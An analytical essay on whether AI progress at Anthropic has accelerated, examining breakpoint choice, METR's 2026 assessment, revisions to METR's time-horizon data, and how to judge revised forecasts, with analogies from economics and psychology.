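Most of the trouble comes from choosing the breakpoint. An ordinary significance test works if the analyst has a reason to expect a change on a particular date and fixes that date before seeing the scores. But an analyst who puts the break where the chart seems to bend has in effect tried every date and kept the best one. With six candidate dates, each tested at the 5% level, steady progress could produce a false alarm as much as 26% of the time. The economist Donald Andrews worked out a correction in 1993. In a standard case, the estimated change has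 to be about three standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of two.

Analysts who use his method usually also avoid placing a break in the first or last 15% of the data. If the break is at the second-newest model, the line after it can pass exactly through the newest model's score, and any luck in that score becomes part of the measured acceleration.

Epoch AI used a different safeguard for one of the curves in its April study. It added a breakpoint only if this improved the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for each extra parameter. A breakpoint adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, so with ten models it must reduce the squared errors by at least 37%. This discourages unnecessary breaks, but it doesn't make the date of the break precise. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a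 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both accelerations probably reflected the rise of reasoning models, yet they were six months apart and one was more than twice as large as the other.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model, compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models on the AECI. Anthropic tried the breakpoint in two places.

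| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio | Record-setting models after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubled the slope ratio. With the later breakpoint, the new slope depends on a single model released 61 days afterward. If that model's score was two points too high, the slope ratio would be too high by about 0.8 with the later breakpoint, but only about 0.3 with the earlier one.

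The release date matters as much as the score. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the second ratio would have been about 2.1. Companies choose release dates for many reasons unrelated to the pace of research. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both ratios, and it said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error bars.

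Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its slope calculation because it fits the trend only to models that set a new record, and Mythos Preview already had a higher score. Under this rule, a model well above the old line steepens the trend, but a model on the old line is left out if a better one came out first, so it can't lower the slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, a rough calculation from the distances above the line gives a slope ratio of about 3.6 with Mythos Preview alone and about 2.3 when Opus 4.7 is added.

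Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is far too soon to show that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research, even if staff had been using it for a while before the announcement. Some readers took Opus 4.7 as proof of this anyway. It did show that whatever made Mythos Preview so good hadn't reached all of Anthropic's models.

The two system cards also give different slopes for the old trend up to Opus 4.6, 15.7 points a year in one and 13.6 in the other. This baseline difference of about 15% matters because a lower starting pace makes any later acceleration look larger.

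### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By November, much more evidence was available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on a visit from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

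METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on the interviews and internal data, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A milestone two years away at the old pace would be about 18 months away if the ratio were 1.3, and eight months away if it were 3.

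Three of the models behind the estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

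These models aren't all independent, so they make the slope less reliable than their number suggests. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes them to be other versions of those models. If so, they add little new information about the pace.

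Adding unreleased models to a trend can also distort it if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, two months before its release. A year's progress would then appear to have taken ten months, and the slope would be a fifth too steep. Dating every model by the same event avoids this error.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

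That makes the single breakpoint in October 2025 a little hard to explain. If help from AI was small at first and grew during 2026, the pace should have kept rising, unless the other causes faded at about the same rate. The 1.9 is best read as an average over a year in which both the pace and its causes may have been changing.

### What could have caused the speed-up

Five explanations have some support, and they lead to different forecasts.

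| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| One unusually large model | The pace returns to normal after a single jump |
| Catching up with competitors | Anthropic slows down once it is level with them |
| Faster growth in computing power, staff or spending | The pace follows those inputs |
| Training aimed at the benchmarks | Scores rise faster than performance on new or real tasks |
| AI helping with research | The pace keeps rising as better models come into use |

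#### One large model

Mythos is a larger family of models than Opus, so Mythos Preview could have been a jump that Anthropic can't repeat every few months. The slope ratio alone is surprisingly bad at detecting this. Suppose there was a jump of 5.8 points and progress then carried on at the old 13.6 points a year. A line from the breakpoint to the newest model would give these ratios:

| Time since the breakpoint | Slope ratio after a jump only | Slope ratio if the pace doubled |
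|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 2.0 |

After six months the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Even after a year, if the jump came a few months after the break, a line fitted to all the models instead of just the newest would still have a ratio of roughly 1.6, which is inside METR's interval.

A better test is whether progress among only the models released after the jump is faster than the old trend. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos Preview to start affecting Anthropic's research. The jump therefore seems to explain only part of the acceleration. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only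 recently reached about twice the old one.

The Opus models also caught up later. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line. The faster rate can't last long, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic has been using Mythos models to train the smaller ones, which would produce a temporary burst of progress.

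#### Catching up

Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and it's easier to improve quickly when competitors have already shown what is possible. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes METR's two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

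The public ECI scores point to an even smaller change. The best score rose by 12.4 points in 2025 and by 7.4 in the first half of 2026, so the annual rate in 2026 was about 1.2 times the 2025 rate. Given Epoch's error bars, the true ratio could be from about 0.5 to 1.9.

Adding companies' figures together can also show an acceleration when no single company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing by a factor of three to four a year, and Anthropic by a factor of about ten. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Benchmark records can accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving one.

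This can't explain METR's figure of 1.9, because that figure compares Anthropic only with its own past. Catching up could explain part of it, but that explanation gets weaker the longer Anthropic keeps up that pace while at the top of the public rankings.

#### Growth in computing power, staff and spending

The old trend already includes years of exponential growth in training compute, so compute can explain a steeper slope only if compute started growing faster. METR says it is confident this didn't happen. dprkay wonders whether that rules out only a steady change in growth, which would leave open a single large increase for Mythos Preview. The answer is probably in data that Anthropic redacted.

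Hiring is harder to dismiss. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, according to dprkay, and one called it the biggest factor. Spending on AI agents is another input. Judging by OpenAI's figures, its heaviest users of agents, the top tenth of its researchers, were each using at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay thinks the real cost may be a tenth of that, but even then the spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. If Anthropic's spending has followed the same path, some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI also depends on a budget that can't keep growing so fast.

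To separate these causes, an analyst would need the growth rate of each input before and after October 2025. METR saw much of this data, including computing power and staff numbers, but the data isn't public.

#### Training aimed at the benchmarks

The AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and companies can train their models on similar tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are unpublished, so their answers are less likely to leak into training data, but Anthropic's staff know what the benchmarks test.

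METR also had reason to think the AECI might understate progress, because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. The best evidence would be Anthropic's success rates on its own research tasks over several months, but Anthropic hasn't published them, as Naam complained. If those rates had also risen at twice the old pace, this explanation would be hard to defend.

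#### AI helping with research

In April, Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. By October METR was attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Both could be right, since Anthropic's staff had six more months with much better models.

The evidence on how much AI helps is weak. In an informal poll in April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The Indian Express reports that in October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times. According to Infobae, METR considered such polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

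Productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so research speeds up by less than its researchers do. How much less is disputed. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one in its poll, or about 40-fold. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress is proportional to some power of productivity, their estimates imply very different results:

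| Whose estimate | Pace with a 4-fold uplift | Pace with a 12-fold uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 40-fold |
| Greenblatt | 1.75 times | 2.7 times | 5.6-fold |

METR's estimate of about 2 is between the two figures for October, so the polls are consistent with it, but they would also fit a much smaller or larger number. These figures are also relative to having no AI, whereas Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

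Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies that coding agents alone give researchers a more than twofold uplift, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He adds that others at METR disagree. The assumption that a line of code has kept its value is doubtful, because agents can easily write long-winded code.

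The timing of a speed-up could provide better evidence of its cause. If AI is the cause, each company's progress should speed up some months after its staff start using a much better model, and the delay should be longer for changes to the early stages of training, which take more time. A company without such a model should see no change. Researchers could test this across several companies, but only if the companies said when their staff started using each model.

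### How well the April signal held up

Anthropic's lower ratio held up very well. The system card for Mythos Preview gives a slope of 28.8 points a year after a break at Opus 4.5, and dprkay gives the slope on METR's November chart as 29. The higher ratio did badly. Its slope of 67.4 points a year would have raised Anthropic's best score by about 34 points between April and October, whereas METR's slope implies a rise of about 15.

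The match isn't fully independent confirmation, because METR's calculation also includes Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Different versions of the AECI may not be exactly comparable. But the models that came after April could have lowered the slope, and they didn't. thezvi also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

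In the spring, people also argued over whether Mythos Preview was above the trend on the public ECI. Todd wrote that outsiders thought it was on trend on the public index but ahead on Anthropic's version, the AECI. A reader replied that both claims came from the same AECI scores, since Epoch hadn't yet published its own. The claims differed because people had converted one set of scores in different ways, not because two measurements disagreed.

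METR's time horizons don't clearly show a doubling of the pace. Going from METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to Faisal's figure of about a work week in November implies a doubling time of about five and a half months. Starting instead from the lowest of Barry's corrected estimates, 5 hours 20 minutes, gives a little over three months. Neither is shorter than the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for models released since 2024. If that pace had nearly doubled, the horizon should have reached several hundred hours by November. This is a rough comparison between different sets of tasks and covers only public models, but it is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's slope ratio to every other measure of AI progress.

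The April signal that Anthropic's scores were rising faster therefore proved correct, as did its estimate of how much faster if one uses the earlier break. It was weak evidence in April because it rested on one exceptional model, so dismissing it as noise was reasonable then, but not by November. The case that AI as a whole is now progressing twice as fast is much weaker, because the ratio for all developers is only 1.4.

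### What Anthropic redacted

According to thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

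Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help other companies go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions hide the evidence needed to tell the rival explanations apart. For example, dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose preferred interpretation appears in METR's report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

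The missing evidence may not all point the same way. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. It concedes the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit as it received more details, and outsiders can't tell which details changed it.

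In one case, METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

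A factor of 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy uses that figure to define "dramatic acceleration". But no measurement described here can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.6. Readers would have learned more from the central estimate and its range than from being told whether the estimate was above or below 2.

Outsiders will be able to check part of METR's result without Anthropic's help. Epoch can score each unreleased Anthropic model on public benchmarks once it comes out, and anyone can make a prediction now. If the best public ECI score rose at 1.9 times its 2025 pace, it would gain about 24 points in a year. Someone who thinks the whole field has sped up as much as Anthropic could predict a rise of more than 18 points during 2027, while someone who thinks the old pace still holds could predict a smaller rise.

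## Checking data and forecasts that were revised later

Within nine days in April 2026, Anthropic published two different slopes for the same period of past progress. The data behind capability forecasts often change after publication. Forecasters also revise the forecasts themselves, sometimes to fix a mistake and sometimes to protect a conclusion. A reader can often tell which by comparing the old and new versions.

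### What separates a correction from an adjustment

An analyst who finds that a scoring program has been marking correct answers wrong should fix it, even though this will change published figures. But people who revise data usually know how each change will affect the result. A revision counts as a correction only if the analyst would have made it whichever way the result moved.

Valid corrections can bias data if the analyst looks for mistakes only when the result is unwelcome. Suppose a benchmark contains ten errors. Five each make progress look 3% faster, and the other five each make it look 3% slower, so they roughly cancel. An analyst who expects fast progress finds and fixes only the five that made it look slower. Every fix is correct, but the five remaining errors now make the trend look 16% too fast.

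Since readers can't see an analyst's motives, the next table lists questions they can ask instead, applied to two revisions METR made in 2026.

| Question | New task suite, January | Curve-fitting fix, March |
|---|---|---|
| Did METR state a reason? | Yes: too few long tasks, and some faulty ones | Yes: a mistake in the fitting method |
| Did the change apply to every model? | No, to 14 of 33 | Yes |
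| Is the old version still available? | Yes, on METR's site | Anyone can rebuild it from the public code |
| Does the conclusion hold on both versions? | Yes, but recent progress looks faster | Yes, with little change |
| Which way did the trend move? | Faster | Slightly slower |

### The new task suite of January 2026

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 34% more tasks than version 1.0. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, so only about 100 of the original 170 stayed the same. It removed or altered tasks mainly because they had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. These are good reasons for the changes, whatever their effect on the trend. METR also admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, which leaves some room for unconscious preference.

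METR also switched its testing software to an open-source program called Inspect at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The horizons were nearly identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example), so most of the revision came from the tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
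|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It didn't test these models on the new suite because they would have needed a different scaffold. If their horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run trend would have become steeper too.

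METR left out other models because they were no longer available or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Fitting the line to fewer models doesn't explain why the doubling time since 2023 fell. METR lists old and new horizons for seven models, and a line through those seven gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 with the new ones. That is a drop of 21%, the same as METR's.

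Replacing only the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions, and keeping the old figures for the other five models, shortens the doubling time from 174 days to 146. About three-quarters of the apparent speed-up since 2023 therefore comes from METR lowering its estimates for two models from 2023. GPT-4's measured ability may have changed only slightly. Its horizon was between three and nine minutes in both the old and new estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range, so a slightly different success rate can change the horizon a lot.

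Many readers took the revision as news about recent models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called faster progress the most relevant news in the update, comparing METR's old doubling time of seven months with a new one of about three and a half. Most of that difference comes from measuring the trend from 2024 instead of 2019, and far less comes from the new tasks.

The conclusion that progress has been faster since 2024 therefore holds with or without the revision, but the revision does shift forecast dates somewhat. Going from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours takes about five months less on version 1.1 than on the earlier version if the trend starts in 2024, and about eight months less if it starts in 2023. Changing the tasks moved the doubling time by about 20%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did.

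### The curve-fitting mistake of March 2026

METR's program was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's successes and failures. Until 3 March 2026 it found the curve that maximised something else:

$$10 \times (\text{fit to the results}) - \beta^2$$

The second term penalizes the slope β. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Here it had no good justification, and it made every curve too shallow.

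A curve that is too shallow lengthens a strong model's horizon, as happened with Opus 4.6 because of its failures on very easy tasks. It shortens a weak model's horizon, because failures on longer tasks fix that end of the curve, and a shallower slope from there reaches 50% at too short a task. The mistake therefore exaggerated progress by raising the newest models' horizons and lowering the oldest models'.

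Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, according to Alexander Barry's note for METR. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, well within its uncertainty interval. METR had published the higher figure 11 days earlier, and many people had already treated it as a sign of acceleration. The correction made METR's best-known result less dramatic, which is some evidence of good faith.

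The disclosure was good but scattered. METR's chart page lists the correction in a dated log but doesn't give its size. Barry's note, 17 days later, gives the size, the formula and a chart of every model before and after the correction. METR's page offers versions 1.0 and 1.1, but not version 1.1 as it stood before the fix. Anyone who wants that version has to put the penalty back into METR's code.

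The fix had only a small effect on the trend. METR calculated the 89-day doubling time in January, before the fix, so it is probably a few days too short. At that rate, two years contain 8.2 doublings, and a 20% cut removes about a third of one. If the newest horizon was too high by that much and the oldest was right, the true doubling time is about 93 days.

The mistake also distorted an argument about whether Opus 4.6 was really a leap. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was close to the old trend line even though its 50% horizon was far above it. The penalty had widened this gap, making the 50% horizon 14 times as long as the 80% one, compared with ten times after the fix. The usual ratio in 2025 was four to six, so the mistake explains only part of the gap.

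The two revisions moved the trend in opposite directions, though January's effect was about five times as large. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Corrections that an analyst considered but didn't make are also worth checking. Most of the alternatives in Barry's note would lower recent 50% horizons further. METR kept its standard method, which a critic could call convenient, but it published the alternatives with their results, so forecasters can use one of them instead.

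### Keeping the data as they stood

Economists have dealt with revised data for much longer. The US government first reported that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revisions put the fall above 8%. A forecaster in February 2009 had only the first figure. To test that forecaster's method fairly, an economist has to use the data as they stood that month. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps past versions of economic data, called vintages, for this purpose. The economist also has to decide in advance which release counts as the outcome, because a prediction that matches the first release may not match later ones.

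METR's two versions make the same test possible for AI. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. METR released version 1.1 later that month. Extending each trend from the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when she made the forecast, gives very different figures for the end of 2026:

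| Trend extended | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was between the long-run trend and the trend since 2023 in version 1.0, the data she had. Someone who looked only at version 1.1 might think she had ignored a trend pointing to at least 45 hours. The older data doesn't completely excuse the forecast, because even in version 1.0 the trend since 2024 gave 62 hours. But if she made a mistake, it was in choosing which years to trust, and she couldn't have known about the new tasks.

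A forecaster can prevent such arguments by saving a copy of the data and naming the version that will decide the outcome. Kinniment and colleagues changed METR's tasks again in November 2026, so a forecast from February about "METR's time horizon" could now come true on one task suite and fail on another.

### Samuelson and the Soviet economy

Forecasters can also revise the date of a forecast so often that it never comes due. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson wrote that Soviet output was about half of American output but growing faster. He expected it to overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), later editions repeated the analysis with later dates. By 1980 the range was 2002 to 2012, and Samuelson hadn't acknowledged that the earlier forecast was failing.

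The earliest date forecast for the Soviet economy to overtake the US economy was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980, after 19 more years of supposedly faster Soviet growth.

A reader with both editions could have found the contradiction by arithmetic. If one economy is half the size of another, the time it needs to catch up depends on the difference between their growth rates:

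$$\text{years to overtake} = \frac{\ln 2}{g_{\text{Soviet}} - g_{\text{US}}}$$

Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) describes Samuelson's graph as starting in 1960. From then, Soviet output had to grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than American output to overtake it in 1984, or 1.9 points faster to overtake it in 1997. At those rates, Soviet output would have been between 73% and 89% of American output by 1980. But *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that American textbooks kept the ratio of Soviet to American output constant for two decades while still describing the Soviet economy as the faster-growing one. The textbooks changed the overtaking dates but kept the growth assumption that had produced the wrong ones.

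The economist Brad DeLong has defended Samuelson, arguing that optimism about Soviet growth followed reasonably from the Solow model, which explains output by technology, capital and labour. In that model, a country that invests heavily can grow faster than a richer one for a while, even if it uses its resources less efficiently. Bryan Caplan disputes DeLong's argument point by point in *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* (Bet On It). DeLong's defence works better for the 1961 forecast than for the later ones, because the extra growth from investment fades in the Solow model as capital accumulates.

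Caplan notes in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* that competing textbooks made errors similar to Samuelson's. Levy and Peart blame part of the optimism on a shared assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient, and on economists' habit of ignoring institutions. A forecaster who checked Samuelson's numbers against a rival textbook would have found agreement, but both books made the same assumption.

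A predicted date can keep receding without the forecaster having been wrong. Suppose a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year, whatever happened before. The median wait is then about 23 years, and it will still be about 23 years after two decades without a breakthrough, so an honest forecaster would have to move the date back every year. This doesn't excuse Samuelson's forecasts, because he predicted a gradual catch-up, in which the gap would have narrowed a little every year. Similarly, an AI forecaster who expects a single unpredictable discovery may honestly keep saying "in about 20 years", but one who extends a trend should be able to point to measurements that are getting closer to the threshold.

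### An update with both numbers in it

Cotra revised her forecast on 5 March 2026, ten months before it was due, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She restated her old median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours, and explained that she had reached it by slightly raising the figure from the long-run trend in case the recent pace was faster. Her new guess was over 100 hours, based on Opus 4.6's results on METR's longest tasks and on large programs, such as a C compiler, that agents had written elsewhere. She added that she didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate literally.

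Cotra may have raised her forecast too much in this update. Faisal's figure for November, about a work week, is at the top of Cotra's old range and well below her new guess, although the tasks had changed by then and the year isn't over. Readers couldn't make this criticism if she had changed the forecast from 24 hours to 100 without saying so.

The new forecast is also harder to score than the old one. It has no range, and Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test it. She wondered whether a time horizon still makes sense for projects that people can divide among a team. These doubts are reasonable, but they mean she replaced a forecast that was likely to fail with one that may never be scored. She could have kept it testable by adding a prediction about something METR could still measure.

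### When every revision goes the same way

If a forecaster makes good use of the evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who expects to move a predicted date earlier next month should move it now. In 1987, William Nordhaus tested published forecasts for predictable revisions. He found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters react to news too slowly.

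According to thezvi, estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the next system card and 1.9 in METR's November report, within about six weeks. The first figure was a lower limit, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. But if the pace is still increasing, a slope averaged from October 2025 onward will keep rising as new models arrive. Anyone who accepts that explanation should already expect the next estimate to be above 1.9.

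Predictions of when AI will become dangerous have mostly moved earlier. Mother Jones describes how the most extreme fears of rogue superintelligence used to be about perhaps the next decade and are now about the next few years. Uneventful years can't explain this shift, because they push predicted dates later. After METR's November report, many people moved their forecasts earlier again, and thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that they were mostly "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and thezvi asks what people had expected the report to find.

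That is a good criticism of anyone who believed the companies and still waited for METR. It is weaker against people who doubted the companies' statements and gave more weight to an outside assessment. The updates are also weaker evidence of a pattern than they appear, because everyone was reacting to the same report. Revisions by the same person or team over several years are more informative. In 2025, for instance, the AI 2027 team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so its revisions were not all in the same direction.

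When deciding whose forecast to rely on, a dated list of a forecaster's old numbers, new numbers and reasons for each change is among the best evidence available before the deadline, but few forecasters keep one. In the same post, thezvi writes that past predictive failures are not what matters, which may be true for someone deciding how to prepare for 2027 rather than whose forecast to rely on.

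## Judging whether the conclusion drove the method

When a forecaster's revisions keep moving in a convenient direction, the forecaster may have started from the conclusion. A motive doesn't refute a forecast, so it is more useful to look for signs of the motive in the method, and to judge the method and the conclusion separately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) does this. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A critic who dismissed Anthropic's report as self-serving would have rejected a conclusion that an outside reviewer shared.

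### Trying every reasonable combination

A forecaster can steer a result only through choices that the data don't settle. To see how much those choices matter, a reviewer can list them, run every reasonable combination and check where the published result falls. Steegen et al. (2016) named this method multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and tried it on a 2013 psychology paper.

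The paper reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. Its researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate a woman's next period, whether to count women who were dating as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. took alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could, which gave 120 consistent combinations of choices for the first study. Only seven, including the published analysis, produced a statistically significant result. If there were no effect, we would expect about six at the usual 5% level.

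The second study was less clear-cut, with significant results for religiosity in 42% of 210 combinations. Much of the variation came from one badly worded answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. The exercise therefore identified wording that a better study would need to fix.

An analyst can do a small version for AI by hand. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gives the date when the time horizon would reach METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours. It varies the years used to fit the trend, the success rate, and whether the analyst keeps the model's odd failures on very short tasks. It assumes that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, as they nearly did in METR's 2025 data.

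| Trend used | 50%, METR's method | 50%, short-task failures removed | 80%, METR's method | 80%, short-task failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | February 2028 | May 2028 | December 2029 | July 2029 |
| Since 2023 | June 2027 | August 2027 | August 2028 | May 2028 |
| Since 2024 | January 2027 | February 2027 | November 2027 | August 2027 |

Someone who published only "January 2027", the earliest of the twelve dates, should explain each choice that led to it, as should someone who published only "December 2029". The choice of trend is the one most worth arguing about because it moves the date by one to two years, while the treatment of short tasks moves it by five months at most.

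METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up does well on this test. The published ratio of 1.9 is near the middle of the 1.1 to 2.9 range that other reasonable analyses gave.

One of the method's inventors has since warned against taking it too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran multiverse analyses on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One team found that any link with well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media. The teams disagreed about which combinations of analysis choices were reasonable, and the method couldn't resolve that disagreement.

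Rohrer and colleagues also object to mixing different questions. The table above does this by combining dates for 50% success with dates for 80% success, which should differ. It is better read as two ranges, January 2027 to May 2028 for 50% and August 2027 to December 2029 for 80%. The share of combinations that give a result is also not the probability of that result. Half of the twelve dates are before 2028, but adding a fourth trend would change that share without changing anything about AI. An analyst could even use a multiverse to mislead, by adding poor combinations until a sound result looked fragile.

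### Asking about the opposite result

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read. One found that executions deterred murder and the other that they didn't. The psychologists swapped the studies' methods for half of the readers, and both groups still tended to rate the study that supported their view as better.

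Five years later Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, corrected the bias by telling people to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Asking people to be fair and objective made little difference.

A reversal test for forecasts is to ask whether you would judge the same kind of evidence the same way if the result had been different. Someone who dismisses METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 because of its wide interval should be just as ready to dismiss a disappointing estimate with an equally wide interval. If you trust Anthropic's staff when they say AI makes them 12 times as productive, you should ask whether you would have trusted the same quick poll if the answer had been 1.2.

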